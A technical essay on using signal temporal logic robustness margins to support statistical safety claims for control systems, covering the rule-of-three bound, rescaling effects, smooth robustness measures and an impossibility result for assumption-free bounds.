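# Using signal temporal logic robustness margins to reduce the samples needed for safety claims

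## Temporal logic margins and the cost of a pass/fail safety claim

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the distance between two cars or the voltage on a wire. Engineers use it to state requirements like "the gap never falls below two metres" precisely and to check a control system's recorded or simulated behaviour against them. The check can return yes or no. It can also return a number called the robustness margin, or margin for short. The margin is positive if the behaviour met the requirement and negative if it broke it, and it serves as a measure of distance to violation.

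Testers often support safety claims about control systems by running the system many times under randomly drawn conditions, counting the failures, and arguing from the count that failures are rare. The rarer failures have to be, the more runs the tester needs, and demanding claims require millions. Each run also has a margin, which takes little computation. If the margins carry usable information about how close the system comes to failing, a tester might be able to support the same claim with fewer runs.

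### The system under test

A neural network, a function whose many numerical weights come from training, can control a physical system. It reads the system's state (positions, speeds, angles) and returns an action such as a steering command. The action changes the state, and the loop repeats until the task ends. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes such a controller as u(t) = π(x(t), θ), where x is the state, u the action and θ the weights, and draws the starting state at random from a probability density. In other systems, the network handles perception and conventional software does the steering. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) simulates a car changing lanes on a highway with an optimising controller that acts on noisy obstacle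 detections. A statistical model trained on real sensor data imitates the detector's errors. Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that driving failures often come from errors that accumulate over many dependent states, which is a reason to judge the whole trajectory and not each decision separately.

Proof is better than testing where it is available. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe how model checking explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms the requirement or produces a counterexample. They explain that deep networks are hard to analyse this way, and hard to be confident in, because they are difficult to interpret and generalise poorly to conditions unlike those of their training. Liu and colleagues note that even a controller trained to maximise its margin can still break the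 requirement, because training may stop at a poor solution or the controller may meet starting conditions it never saw. Their remedy builds constraints into the controller that guarantee the requirement, but it relies on an explicit model of the dynamics, so testers who have only a black box still have to test it by running it.

A *run* is one complete trajectory of the controlled system, simulated or recorded. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) collects everything uncertain about a run into one list of numbers w: the starting condition, the disturbances along the way and the sensor noise. Fixing w fixes the run, so all the randomness comes from w. The *operating distribution* is the probability distribution of w under which the tester makes the safety claim, and the *failure probability*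 p is the probability that a run with w drawn from this distribution breaks the requirement.

A system's failure probability depends on the distribution of conditions it operates in. A car with p = 1e-5 on dry roads may have p = 1e-2 on ice, which cannot be learned from any number of dry-road runs. Scher and colleagues assume that the distribution of w is known, and the statistics below depend on that assumption. It is reasonable in a simulator, where someone has specified the distribution, but it is a substantial assumption for a fleet on public roads.

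### How the margin works

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, describes it as extending earlier real-time logics by adding numerical predicates, which are comparisons such as x < 6. In one of their examples, a signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger switches on, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300.

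An STL requirement is a formula that combines comparisons of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where f is a function of the state x, using "not", "and" and "until". "Or", "always" and "eventually" can be defined from these three. Each temporal operator has a time window [a, b], measured from the current time t.

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Margin at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | the comparison is true at t | the value of f(x) at t |
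| not φ | φ does not hold at t | minus the margin of φ |
| φ and ψ | both hold at t | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds at t | the larger of the two margins |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment of the window | the minimum of φ's margin over the window |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment of the window | the maximum of φ's margin over the window |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment t′ of the window, and φ holds from t up to t′ | the maximum, over t′ in the window, of the smaller of ψ's margin at t′ and φ's lowest margin from t to t′ |

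Robustness margins came later than STL itself. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) developed them for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Its motivating example compares two signals against one requirement: if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals pass, so a pass/fail verdict doesn't distinguish them, but one passes so narrowly that it fails when a little bounded noise is added.

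*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) restated the margin for STL in a way that makes it look like a natural extension of pass/fail logic. If true is +1 and false is −1, then "and" is a minimum, "or" is a maximum and "not" is a change of sign, and these three operations are enough to calculate the pass/fail value of any formula. Replacing the ±1 of each basic comparison with the actual value of f(x), while keeping every other rule the same, gives the margin.

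*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) states as a theorem that a run satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if its margin is negative. A margin of zero leaves the verdict open, because a point on the boundary of a set has distance zero from it whether or not the point belongs to the set. If zero counts as a pass, the failure probability is the probability of a negative margin.

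In a small example of the calculation, one car follows another. The distance between them must always be at least 2 m, and the speed error must at some point be at most 1 m/s. With d for distance and e for speed error, the STL formula is always (d − 2 ≥ 0) and eventually (1 − e ≥ 0), where both windows cover the whole run of six samples.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
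| Distance d (m) | 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| d − 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Speed error e (m/s) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 − e | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the d − 2 row, which is 0.8, at the fourth sample, where the cars are closest. "Eventually" takes the maximum of the 1 − e row, which is 0.5, at the end. The four negative entries in that row don't lower the result because the speed error has to be small only once. "And" takes the smaller of 0.8 and 0.5, so the run passes with a margin of 0.5. If the gap had shrunk to 1.9 m at the fourth sample, the distance part and the whole run would both have scored −0.1, however well the car matched its target speed.

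The algorithm of Donzé and colleagues computes robustness margins in time proportional to the number of samples in the signal, which is fast enough that they propose it as a routine add-on to simulation software.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a tester makes n independent runs from the operating distribution and none fails. If the failure probability is p, each run passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability

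(1 − p)^n.

For large p this is tiny, so a clean record is evidence against large p. To make a statement at 95% confidence, the tester rules out every value of p under which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and that ln(0.05) is −2.996. Medical statisticians call the result the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new procedure and are tempted to report a complication rate of zero. They credit the formula to Hanley and advise using it for n above 30. At n = 30 the exact limit is 0.095 and the approximation gives 0.1, so the approximation is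 slightly conservative.

For 10,000 clean runs the limit is 3.0e-4, or about one failure in 3,300 runs. Any use of margins has to improve on this baseline. Lowering the limit by a factor of 300, to 1e-6, takes about 300 times as many clean runs (2,995,731). Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.5 times as many, because it replaces the 3 in the formula with 4.6.

Whether 3 million runs are feasible depends on the simulator. Maler and Ničković report that simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex analog circuit often takes hours or days. At one hour per run, 3 million runs would take about 340 years of machine time. Spreading them over many machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total machine time.

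To have decent odds of passing the test, the system also has to be roughly ten times safer than the figure the test will support. If its true failure probability is exactly 1e-6, a campaign of 3 million runs has only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. At a true value of 1e-7, the chance is about 74%.

The same reasoning applies when some runs fail. If k of n runs fail, the limit is the largest failure probability p that gives at least a 5% chance of k or fewer failures. One failure in 10,000 runs raises the limit from 3.0e-4 to 4.7e-4, and two raise it to 6.3e-4. This limit is the *pass/fail bound*. It depends only on the numbers of runs and failures.

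The pass/fail bound assumes nothing about the system's internals, so the controller can be a neural network or a lookup table, and its behavior can be smooth or erratic. The bound does assume that the runs are independent and come from the operating distribution, and that the tester chose n in advance instead of adding runs until the result looked acceptable. It also assumes that the system stays the same throughout testing. If a developer retrains the controller after a failure and keeps adding to the old total, the count combines runs from two different systems.

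### Estimating the probability itself

A limit is sometimes less than a tester wants. To compare two controllers, or to tell whether a change has helped, one needs an estimate of p. Plain Monte Carlo simulation, which samples runs from the operating distribution as they come, estimates p by the fraction of runs that fail. The standard deviation of that fraction is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is

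1/√(np).

In n runs with failure probability p, the expected number of failures is np, so the accuracy of an estimate of p depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If p is 1e-6, that means 100 million runs, more than thirty times as many as it takes to support the claim "at most 1e-6" when no run fails.

Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate the difficulty with a failure probability p of 1e-4 and 100 simulations. The chance that none of them fails is 99%. The relative error is 10, meaning that the typical deviation is ten times the quantity being estimated. Even the 10,000-run baseline yields only one expected failure at this p, with a relative error of 1 and a 37% chance of seeing no failures. Scher and colleagues observe that the better the system performs, the harder it is to determine how often it fails.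 Each tenfold reduction in p requires ten times as many runs for the same relative error.

### Valid bounds and other numbers

"At most 3.0e-4 with 95% confidence" and "about 3.0e-4" are different kinds of statement, and methods that use margins produce both kinds. A *valid bound* is an upper limit on the failure probability that is correct with at least the stated confidence, for every system that meets the stated assumptions. In symbols, if U is the limit that a procedure computes from the data, the procedure is valid at 95% when

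P(U ≥ p) ≥ 0.95

for every such system. The probability here refers to repetitions of the whole test campaign, with fresh runs each time. Statisticians call it the coverage of the procedure. The blog Decision Science News shows it by simulation, with true failure rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003: for a 95% limit, about 95% of the computed limits should land above the true rate and 5% below.

The pass/fail bound passes this test because it falls below the true p only when the tester sees so few failures that, at the true p, the chance of seeing that many or fewer was less than 5%. This happens in fewer than 5% of campaigns, whatever the system is.

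A point estimate provides no such guarantee. When no sampled run fails, the Monte Carlo estimate of the failure probability is 0, which nobody should read as a safety claim.

Intervals whose coverage is only approximate are riskier. The textbook upper limit adds 1.645 estimated standard deviations to the estimated failure rate, assuming the estimate roughly follows a bell curve. This works well with hundreds of failures in the data, which a rare-event problem by definition does not have. If p is 1e-4 and n is 10,000, 37% of campaigns have no failures. In those campaigns the estimated rate and its estimated standard deviation are both 0, so the "95%" upper limit is also 0. The limit therefore covers the true rate in only about 63% of campaigns. An interval from a fitted curve needs the same caution, because its stated 95% coverage may hold only if the curve has the right shape or only as the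 data grow without limit.

A valid bound must also be low to be useful, since a procedure that always answers "p is at most 1" is valid. A valid bound also makes a poor estimate of p. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% limits, chosen to be conservative, may backfire in later predictions or decisions. For example, a fleet operator who multiplies 3.0e-4 by the number of trips per year gets a ceiling on the expected number of failures, and could be badly misled by planning as though that many will happen. The paper recommends using prior information openly, with a full probability distribution over p instead of one cautious number. This is a sensible way to make decisions, but the answer then depends on the prior, and a regulator may not share the developer's.

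### What the count leaves out

If two controllers each complete 10,000 runs without violating the same requirement, the pass/fail bound on failure probability is 3.0e-4 for both, even if controller A's lowest margin is 0.9 and controller B has forty runs with margins under 0.01. The bound is calculated only from the number of passes and failures, so it leaves out the margins that would lead most engineers to prefer riding with A.

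Donzé and colleagues mention this intuition almost in passing in their 2013 paper, where they say that margins can increase confidence in incomplete testing if all the sampled behaviours satisfy the requirement robustly. They don't quantify the increase, but a safety claim needs a figure for it.

One response is to base the claim on a measure of risk other than failure probability. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) notes that risk is often defined as a failure probability but can also be a property of a cost distribution, such as its expected value or variance. The paper focuses on measures of the distribution's high-cost tail and uses them to quantify the risk that a system lacks robustness against failure. Such measures would immediately distinguish controller A from controller B. They describe the margin by which a system meets its requirement, but they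 do not show that failures occur less than once in a million runs.

To use margins to bound the failure probability itself, the tester has to infer something about failing runs that nobody has yet observed from runs that passed. That inference requires an assumption, for instance about how abruptly the margin can change when conditions change, or about how quickly low margins become rare. The pass/fail bound needs no such assumption. A comparison of ways to use the 10,000 margins therefore has to cover how far below 3.0e-4 each one brings the limit, what the tester has to assume about the system, and whether the resulting number is still a valid bound.

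## What the margin measures and what changes when it is rescaled

In the car-following example, the run passed with a margin of 0.5, so it is guaranteed to still pass if the recorded distance and speed error change by less than 0.5 at every moment. The same guarantee holds for any STL formula whose basic comparisons meet one condition.

### A distance between signals

The condition is that the function f in each comparison f(x) ≥ 0 must have a *Lipschitz constant* of at most 1, meaning that f changes by at most one unit per unit change in the state x. The function d − 2 meets this condition, since moving the car by 10 cm changes its value by 10 cm.

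Suppose two signals x and y differ by at most δ at every moment. Writing ρ for the margin, the property is

|ρ(x) − ρ(y)| ≤ δ.

If x passes with a margin larger than δ, then y has a positive margin and passes too. Likewise, if x fails by more than δ, y also fails.

The proof works outward from the basic comparisons, whose values change by at most δ by assumption. "Not" flips the sign of a value, which doesn't affect the size of the change. If every number in a list changes by at most δ, so does the minimum. It cannot rise by more than δ, because the entry that was smallest has risen by at most δ, and it cannot fall by more, because no entry has. The same holds for the maximum, and every STL operator uses only negation, minimum and maximum. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, in which each comparison has its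 own constant and "and" takes the larger of the constants of its two parts. If the formula measures the gap in centimetres and the signal is in metres, the constant is 100, so a margin of 50 protects against only half a metre of change.

The margin can understate the true distance to a violation. Every number satisfies "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 1", so no change to x can violate it, yet at x = 0.5 the margin is only 0.5. Fainekos and Pappas also defined the exact distance to the nearest violating signal, but it is generally hard to compute. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* restates their result that the margin of a passing run never exceeds this distance, so using the margin in its place is conservative.

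The margin gives the distance from one signal to a violation, which does not depend on the operating distribution. A failure probability also depends on how often the system covers that distance. For example, a controller whose margin always falls between 0.01 and 0.02 never fails, but one whose margin is 5 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and −1 in the remaining run has a failure probability of 1e-3.

The distance is also measured on the signal, whereas the tester samples conditions such as gusts and sensor errors, and a small gust may move the trajectory a little or a lot. To relate these conditions to the signal, Das and colleagues bound how far a disturbance of a given size can push the trajectory. For a linear system, they compute this bound from the matrix that defines the dynamics, but a tester with a black-box controller does not have that matrix.

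### The same runs on three scales

Replacing every margin ρ with g(ρ), where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0, keeps positive margins positive and negative margins negative, so the verdicts and the failure probability stay the same. The order of the runs doesn't change either. The rescaling changes only the spacing between margins, and therefore the form of the *tail*, the part of the margin distribution at and below some small threshold. The tail contains the failures and the *near misses*, which are runs that passed with a margin below the threshold.

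Suppose a car must be at least 10 m behind the vehicle ahead when the car starts to brake. The distance margin is the gap minus 10 m. Dividing this margin by the closing speed gives the time until the gap would shrink to 10 m, a version of time to collision that is zero when the gap is 10 m. The log-like scale replaces a distance margin m by ln(1 + m) if m is positive and by −ln(1 − m) if m is negative.

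| Run | Closing speed (m/s) | Distance margin (m) | Time margin (s) | Log-like margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.69 |

On all three scales, run 5 is the only failure. The log-like scale keeps the distance order but reduces the relative differences between the safe runs. Run 1 has 20 times the margin of run 4 in metres and about 4 times on the log-like scale. Among the passing runs, run 4 has the smallest distance margin, but run 3 has the smallest time margin because it was closing at 8 m/s. Time to collision gives the same verdicts as distance, but it is a rescaling of distance only if every run has the same closing speed.

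The spacing of the margin values matters when a curve is fitted to them. Suppose that out of 10,000 runs, 400 have a distance margin below 10 m, 20 have one below 5 m, and none fails. With a simple exponential curve, the count falls by a constant factor for each unit of margin. In metres, it falls by a factor of 20 over 5 m, so the curve gives one run below zero, or a failure probability of 1e-4. On the log-like scale, the thresholds become 2.40 and 1.79, and the same rule gives 0.003 runs below zero, or about 3e-7. The estimates differ by a factor of about 350, and the runs provide no evidence for choosing between them. The pass/fail bound is 3.0e-4 on both scales.

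This problem also arises with real ocean data. *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan, 2010) estimates the height that North Sea waves exceed about once in 100 years. Fitting an extreme value model to weekly maximum wave heights gave 14.66 m. Fitting it to the squared heights, which are proportional to the drag force on a platform, and converting back gave 16.27 m. The model's *shape parameter*, which sets how fast the tail thins out and whether it ends, was −0.12 for the heights and 0.11 for their squares. The negative value implies that wave height has an upper limit, while the positive value implies that it has none. The 95% intervals for the two shape parameters do not overlap.

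Linear changes of scale, such as converting metres to feet, do not cause this. Wadsworth and colleagues also prove that if the true shape parameter is zero or negative, raising the data to a power leaves that parameter unchanged in the limit of ever more extreme data. Real data sets fall well short of that limit, so the fitted value does shift. They therefore estimate the best power along with the other parameters, so that the final uncertainty includes the choice of scale. However, this method requires strictly positive data, and margins pass through zero at the boundary between satisfying and violating the requirement, which is the region that matters for a safety claim.

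*Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) shows that some increasing transformation always makes the extreme value approximation exact, so a suitable scale exists. It gives the example of random circles, where an extreme value model fits the largest areas well and the largest radii less well, although area and radius determine each other. Finding the right transformation requires knowledge of the distribution that the tester lacks. Switching to a measure that ranks the runs in a different order is another source of disagreement between estimates, and estimates from road data shift with the analyst's measure of closeness.

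Methods that use only the order of the margins avoid the problem. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* gives the example of a circuit whose voltage must stay below 1 from two seconds onwards. Its margin is at least about 0.38 with probability at least 0.9. On the log-like scale 0.38 becomes 0.32, and the statement still describes the same set of runs. The average margin of the worst 10% of runs cannot be converted this way, because an average depends on the distances between margins. For the same reason, the paper's confidence limit for the 10% point uses only the fraction of runs below each value, while its limit for the average of the worst 10% widens in proportion to the range of possible margins.

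### How a formula can lose information

These methods are unaffected when a single function g rescales the finished margin, but rescaling one comparison inside the formula can affect them. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) considers a rule that a car's speed must exceed 20 km/h whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment the margin is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20, and the run's margin is the lowest of these values. The engine term can reach the thousands and the speed term only the tens, so one can completely mask the other's effect on the margin.

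Changing units can reverse the order of two runs' margins. Suppose one run holds 3,990 rpm at 15 km/h and another holds 4,500 rpm at 35 km/h. Their margins are 10 and 15, so the first looks closer to failure. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour raises the first margin to 600 and leaves the second at 15. Both runs still pass, so the change doesn't affect a count of failures, but a list of near misses would contain different runs.

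Dividing by a typical range helps only if the range suits the term that set the margin. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a formula that joins a speed limit to an engine condition with "or". A speed margin of 45 becomes 0.02 when divided by the engine term's maximum of 2,100, but 0.9 when divided by the speed term's own maximum of 50. The paper proposes rescaling by the range of whichever part of the formula determined the result. This can also reorder runs, since different parts may determine the margin in different runs. Zhang and colleagues, who search for failures and don't need a single score, never combine the two terms. Their algorithm chooses which part of the formula to try to violate next, and its results hardly change with the units.

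The margin also loses information because it depends on a single moment of the run. In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, a delivery robot has to visit two regions and avoid two others, and four visibly different paths all have a margin of 0.25. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving example in which two cars have equal margins for the lane rule because they leave their lane by the same maximum distance, although only one returns. For an "always" requirement, the worst moment decides whether the run passes, so the margin should depend on it. But a run that spends ten seconds half a metre from the limit has more opportunity to fail than one that comes that close for an instant, and both get the same margin. A single faulty sensor reading can also determine the margin.

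Yes/no predicates cause a third kind of loss. For example, the rule "if the other car is in the same lane, keep a safe distance" might score "in the same lane" as +1 or −1. Whenever the other car is in a different lane, the rule's value is then 1 or the spare distance in metres, whichever is larger. Any run in which the other car passes in a different lane with less than a metre to spare therefore has a margin of at most 1, and many runs will have exactly 1. Every failure by more than a metre has a margin of exactly −1. If all the predicates are yes/no, the margin shows only whether the run passed or failed.

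These ties put lumps in the distribution that a smooth curve cannot fit. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that equal margins can also stall methods that steer simulations towards failure. The designer can often avoid ties by replacing the yes/no predicate with a graded one. For example, Halder and colleagues score "in lane" as half the lane width minus the car's deviation from its reference path, in metres.

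### Smooth and averaged measures

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the minimum and maximum, mostly because the standard margin is awkward for training a controller. Small changes at most moments of a run leave the margin unchanged, so they give the optimiser no gradient to follow. For a safety claim, a replacement's sign must still correctly show whether the run met the specification.

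| Replacement for minimum and maximum | Does a positive value prove a pass? | Does a negative value prove a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard margin) | yes | yes |
| Log-sum-exp for both | no | no |
| Smooth versions that err low for both | yes | no |
| Softmax for both | no | no |
| Plain average for both | no | no |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | yes |

Log-sum-exp replaces the maximum of m values a₁, …, aₘ with

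(1/k) ln(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ)),

and the minimum with minus the same expression applied to −a₁, …, −aₘ. The larger the setting k, the closer the result. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) gives the maximum error as ln(m)/k. The smooth minimum errs low, which is safe, but the smooth maximum errs high. If an "eventually" covers 600 samples that all have the value −0.1, the requirement fails, yet with k = 10 the smooth value is −0.1 + 0.64 = 0.54.

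*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) avoids this by using a smooth maximum that also underestimates the true one. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) does the same for a two-part "or" by subtracting ln(2)/k from the log-sum-exp maximum. If "not" applies only to basic comparisons, the smooth value then never exceeds the true margin. Some passing runs may get negative values, so counting negatives can overstate the failures. An upper limit on the probability of a negative smooth value is therefore also an upper limit on the failure probability, though a looser one.

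Softmax, a weighted average that favours the largest values, can fail in the opposite direction. For an "eventually" over the values 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2, the true margin is 0.1, but softmax with k = 1 gives −0.25. *TLINet* (2024) reports a similar case and proposes a modified softmax that keeps the sign correct if its settings satisfy a stated inequality.

Averages reflect how long and how strongly a run satisfies the requirement, but a plain average can hide a violation. For example, the values 1, 1, 1 and −0.5 average 0.63. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, prevent this by treating passes and failures separately. They first normalise the signals to lie between −1 and 1. For "and" or "always", if all the values are positive, the score is found by adding 1 to each value, taking the geometric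 mean and subtracting 1. Otherwise, the score is the average with every positive value set to zero. They prove that the score always has the same sign as the standard margin. Liu and colleagues likewise train their neural network controllers on a smooth measure that is positive exactly when the formula holds.

A score can have the correct sign without preserving the distance guarantee. If an "always" requirement covers 100 samples, 99 of them at 0.5 and one at 0.001, the standard margin is 0.001 and the arithmetic-geometric score is 0.494. A second run with every sample at 0.1 gets 0.1 on both measures, so the two measures rank the runs in opposite order. Lowering the first run's weak sample by 0.002 turns the pass into a failure and drops its arithmetic-geometric score to just below zero. Mehdipour and colleagues argue that their measure leaves more room for disturbances because it rewards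 satisfaction at many moments. That may help someone designing a controller. The jump is a serious drawback for estimating how often runs fail, because a run on the edge of failure can score nearly the same as one that passes comfortably, and near misses no longer gather near zero, where a tester would look for them.

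## What margins add when nothing is assumed about their distribution

After 10,000 clean runs the pass/fail bound is 3.0e-4, whatever the margins were. Even if the lowest margin was 0.9, no method that is valid for every system can use the margins to reliably lower the limit to 1e-6. Any such method would return a limit that low in only about one campaign in twenty, and a method that ignores the runs can do so just as often.

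### A system and its faulty twin

Suppose a procedure takes n independent runs and returns an upper limit U on the failure probability. It may use the margins, or the whole trajectories, in any way. The only requirement is that U is a valid bound at confidence 1 − α for every system.

For any system that never fails, we can construct a second system that fails with probability p. In each run, the second system behaves exactly like the original with probability 1 − p and otherwise fails with a margin of, say, −1.

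In n runs of the twin, the fault stays hidden with probability (1 − p)^n. When it does, the runs have exactly the same distribution as n runs of the original, margins included, so the procedure returns a limit below p just as often as it would for the original. If A is the probability of getting U < p on the original, the probability of getting U < p on the twin is at least (1 − p)^n · A. For the twin such a limit is an error, and validity allows errors in at most a fraction α of campaigns. Hence

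A ≤ α / (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1e-3, n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side, α/(1 − p)^n, is 0.05/0.368, or 13.6%. Even on a perfect system, a valid procedure can claim "below 1e-3" from 1,000 runs in at most 13.6% of campaigns. The cap reaches 100% only when (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05, which takes 2,995 runs, the same number of failure-free runs that the pass/fail bound needs for this claim.

For 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, the caps are as follows.

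| Claim about the failure probability | Highest chance of reaching it on a system that never fails |
|---|---|
| below 1e-6 | 5.05% |
| below 1e-5 | 5.5% |
| below 1e-4 | 13.6% |
| below 2e-4 | 37% |
| below 3e-4 | 100% |

Suppose the tester reports an upper limit of 1e-5 on the failure probability whenever all 10,000 margins exceed 0.5, and the pass/fail bound otherwise. Controller A, whose margins always exceed 0.5, gets 1e-5 every time. Now consider a second controller that behaves like A except that it fails once in 10,000 runs on average. It shows no failure in 37% of campaigns, and in those the rule reports a limit ten times too low. The rule therefore has 63% confidence instead of the advertised 95%.

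The 10,000 runs can't confirm that the controller would give warning before it breaks, because the twin, which breaks without warning, would usually have produced similar runs. An engineer may object that the twin is contrived and that real controllers don't break without warning. That may be true of a particular controller, but it is an assumption about how the controller fails, and a tester who relies on it should state it.

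Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, proved a closely related limit for a different problem. They ask whether a learning algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one training point rarely changes its prediction by more than a set tolerance. Their tester can run the algorithm on as many constructed datasets as it likes but can't inspect its workings. If large changes occur with true probability δ*, and the tester wants to show that this probability is at most δ, any test that is valid without assumptions succeeds with probability at most

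α · ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^κ,

where κ is roughly the number of independent datasets that the available data can supply. With δ* = 0 this is the formula above, with datasets in place of runs. The general form also covers a system that does fail occasionally. If the true failure probability is 1e-4, the cap on claiming "below 1e-3" from 1,000 runs drops from 13.6% to 12.3%.

Kim and Barber also build a slightly altered twin in their proof. They then show that a simple test reaches the limit in the cases of most interest here. The test splits the data once, measures how much each prediction changes, and counts the changes that exceed the tolerance. The sizes of those changes correspond to margins, and the optimal test uses them only to check whether each change exceeds the tolerance.

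### A coin toss does as well as the margins

The same is true for runs. Suppose a tester claims "below p" only after a clean record and heads on a biased coin, which lands heads with probability α/(1 − p)^n. (If this number exceeds 1, the tester skips the coin.) A system that never fails always has a clean record, so the tester makes the claim with probability α/(1 − p)^n, which is exactly the cap. A system with failure probability p has a clean record with probability (1 − p)^n, so the tester makes the claim with probability α, as validity requires, and less often for less safe systems.

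One random number can replace the separate coins for each p. The tester draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and, after a clean record, returns

1 − (α/u)^(1/n) if u is larger than α, and 0 otherwise.

At u = 1 this is the ordinary pass/fail bound, and every other draw gives a lower limit. With 10,000 runs, half of all campaigns without a failure would return a limit below 2.3e-4, and one in twenty would return 0. No regulator should accept a safety case that depends on a random draw, and the ordinary bound doesn't use one. But the randomized rule attains the cap for every p using only the number of failures, so no procedure that uses the margins can do better on a system that never fails.

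Assuming that the margin has a continuous distribution, as some results about margins do, doesn't help. The argument doesn't depend on how badly the twin fails, so the margins of its failing runs can be spread smoothly between −2 and −1, which makes its distribution continuous whenever the original's is. An assumption helps only if it excludes the twin by relating the failing runs to the passing ones. Luo and Barber (2024) met the same difficulty in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, when they studied a learning algorithm's average performance over training sets. They expected that assuming stability might overcome their limit, but it did so only when the stability was so strong that the trained models were essentially not random.

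A tester with a simulator can also choose the conditions instead of drawing them. The twin then fails on a block of conditions with total probability p, placed at random so that any given condition lies inside it with probability p. This requires an operating distribution that can be divided finely enough. The chance that any of n tested conditions falls in the block is at most np, however the tester chooses them, even using earlier margins. The chance of claiming "below p" on the original is therefore at most α + np. For 10,000 runs, p = 1e-6 and α = 5%, this bound is 6%.

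### The lowest margin as a guarantee

Margins can still strengthen the claim that goes with a given failure probability. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, use the lowest of N observed margins as a lower limit for almost all future runs. Their theorem states that, with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)^N,

at least a fraction 1 − ε of runs have a margin at or above the lowest one observed. They derive it from scenario optimisation, a theory of how well a solution fitted to sampled constraints holds up on new ones. Here the problem has a single unknown, the limit itself, and each run adds one constraint.

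The result also follows directly. The lowest observed margin is too high to serve as a limit only if none of the N runs is among the worst runs, which together have probability ε. This happens with probability (1 − ε)^N, which doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of state variables.

For confidence γ, the tester needs N ≥ log(1 − γ)/log(1 − ε) runs, which is again 2,995 for γ = 0.95 and ε = 1e-3. This is the pass/fail formula with "fails" replaced by "has a margin below the lowest one observed". After 10,000 runs, the failure count supports "at most 0.03% of runs have a negative margin" for both controllers from the first section. For controller A, the lowest margin from the same runs supports the stronger claim "at most 0.03% of runs have a margin below 0.9", but it doesn't reduce the 0.03%.

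The tester can use a higher-ranked margin in the same way. If k runs have margins below the chosen one, the upper bound on the fraction of future runs that fall below it equals the pass/fail bound for k failures.

| Limit taken from 10,000 runs | Runs below it | Fraction of future runs below it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin | 0 | at most 3.0e-4 |
| Second lowest | 1 | at most 4.7e-4 |
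| Third lowest | 2 | at most 6.3e-4 |
| 41st lowest | 40 | at most 5.2e-3 |

Each row holds on its own with 95% confidence, provided the tester chose the rank before seeing the margins. The tester can instead fix a margin threshold in advance. Controller B had forty runs with margins under 0.01, so a tester who had chosen that threshold could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.52% of B's runs fall below it.

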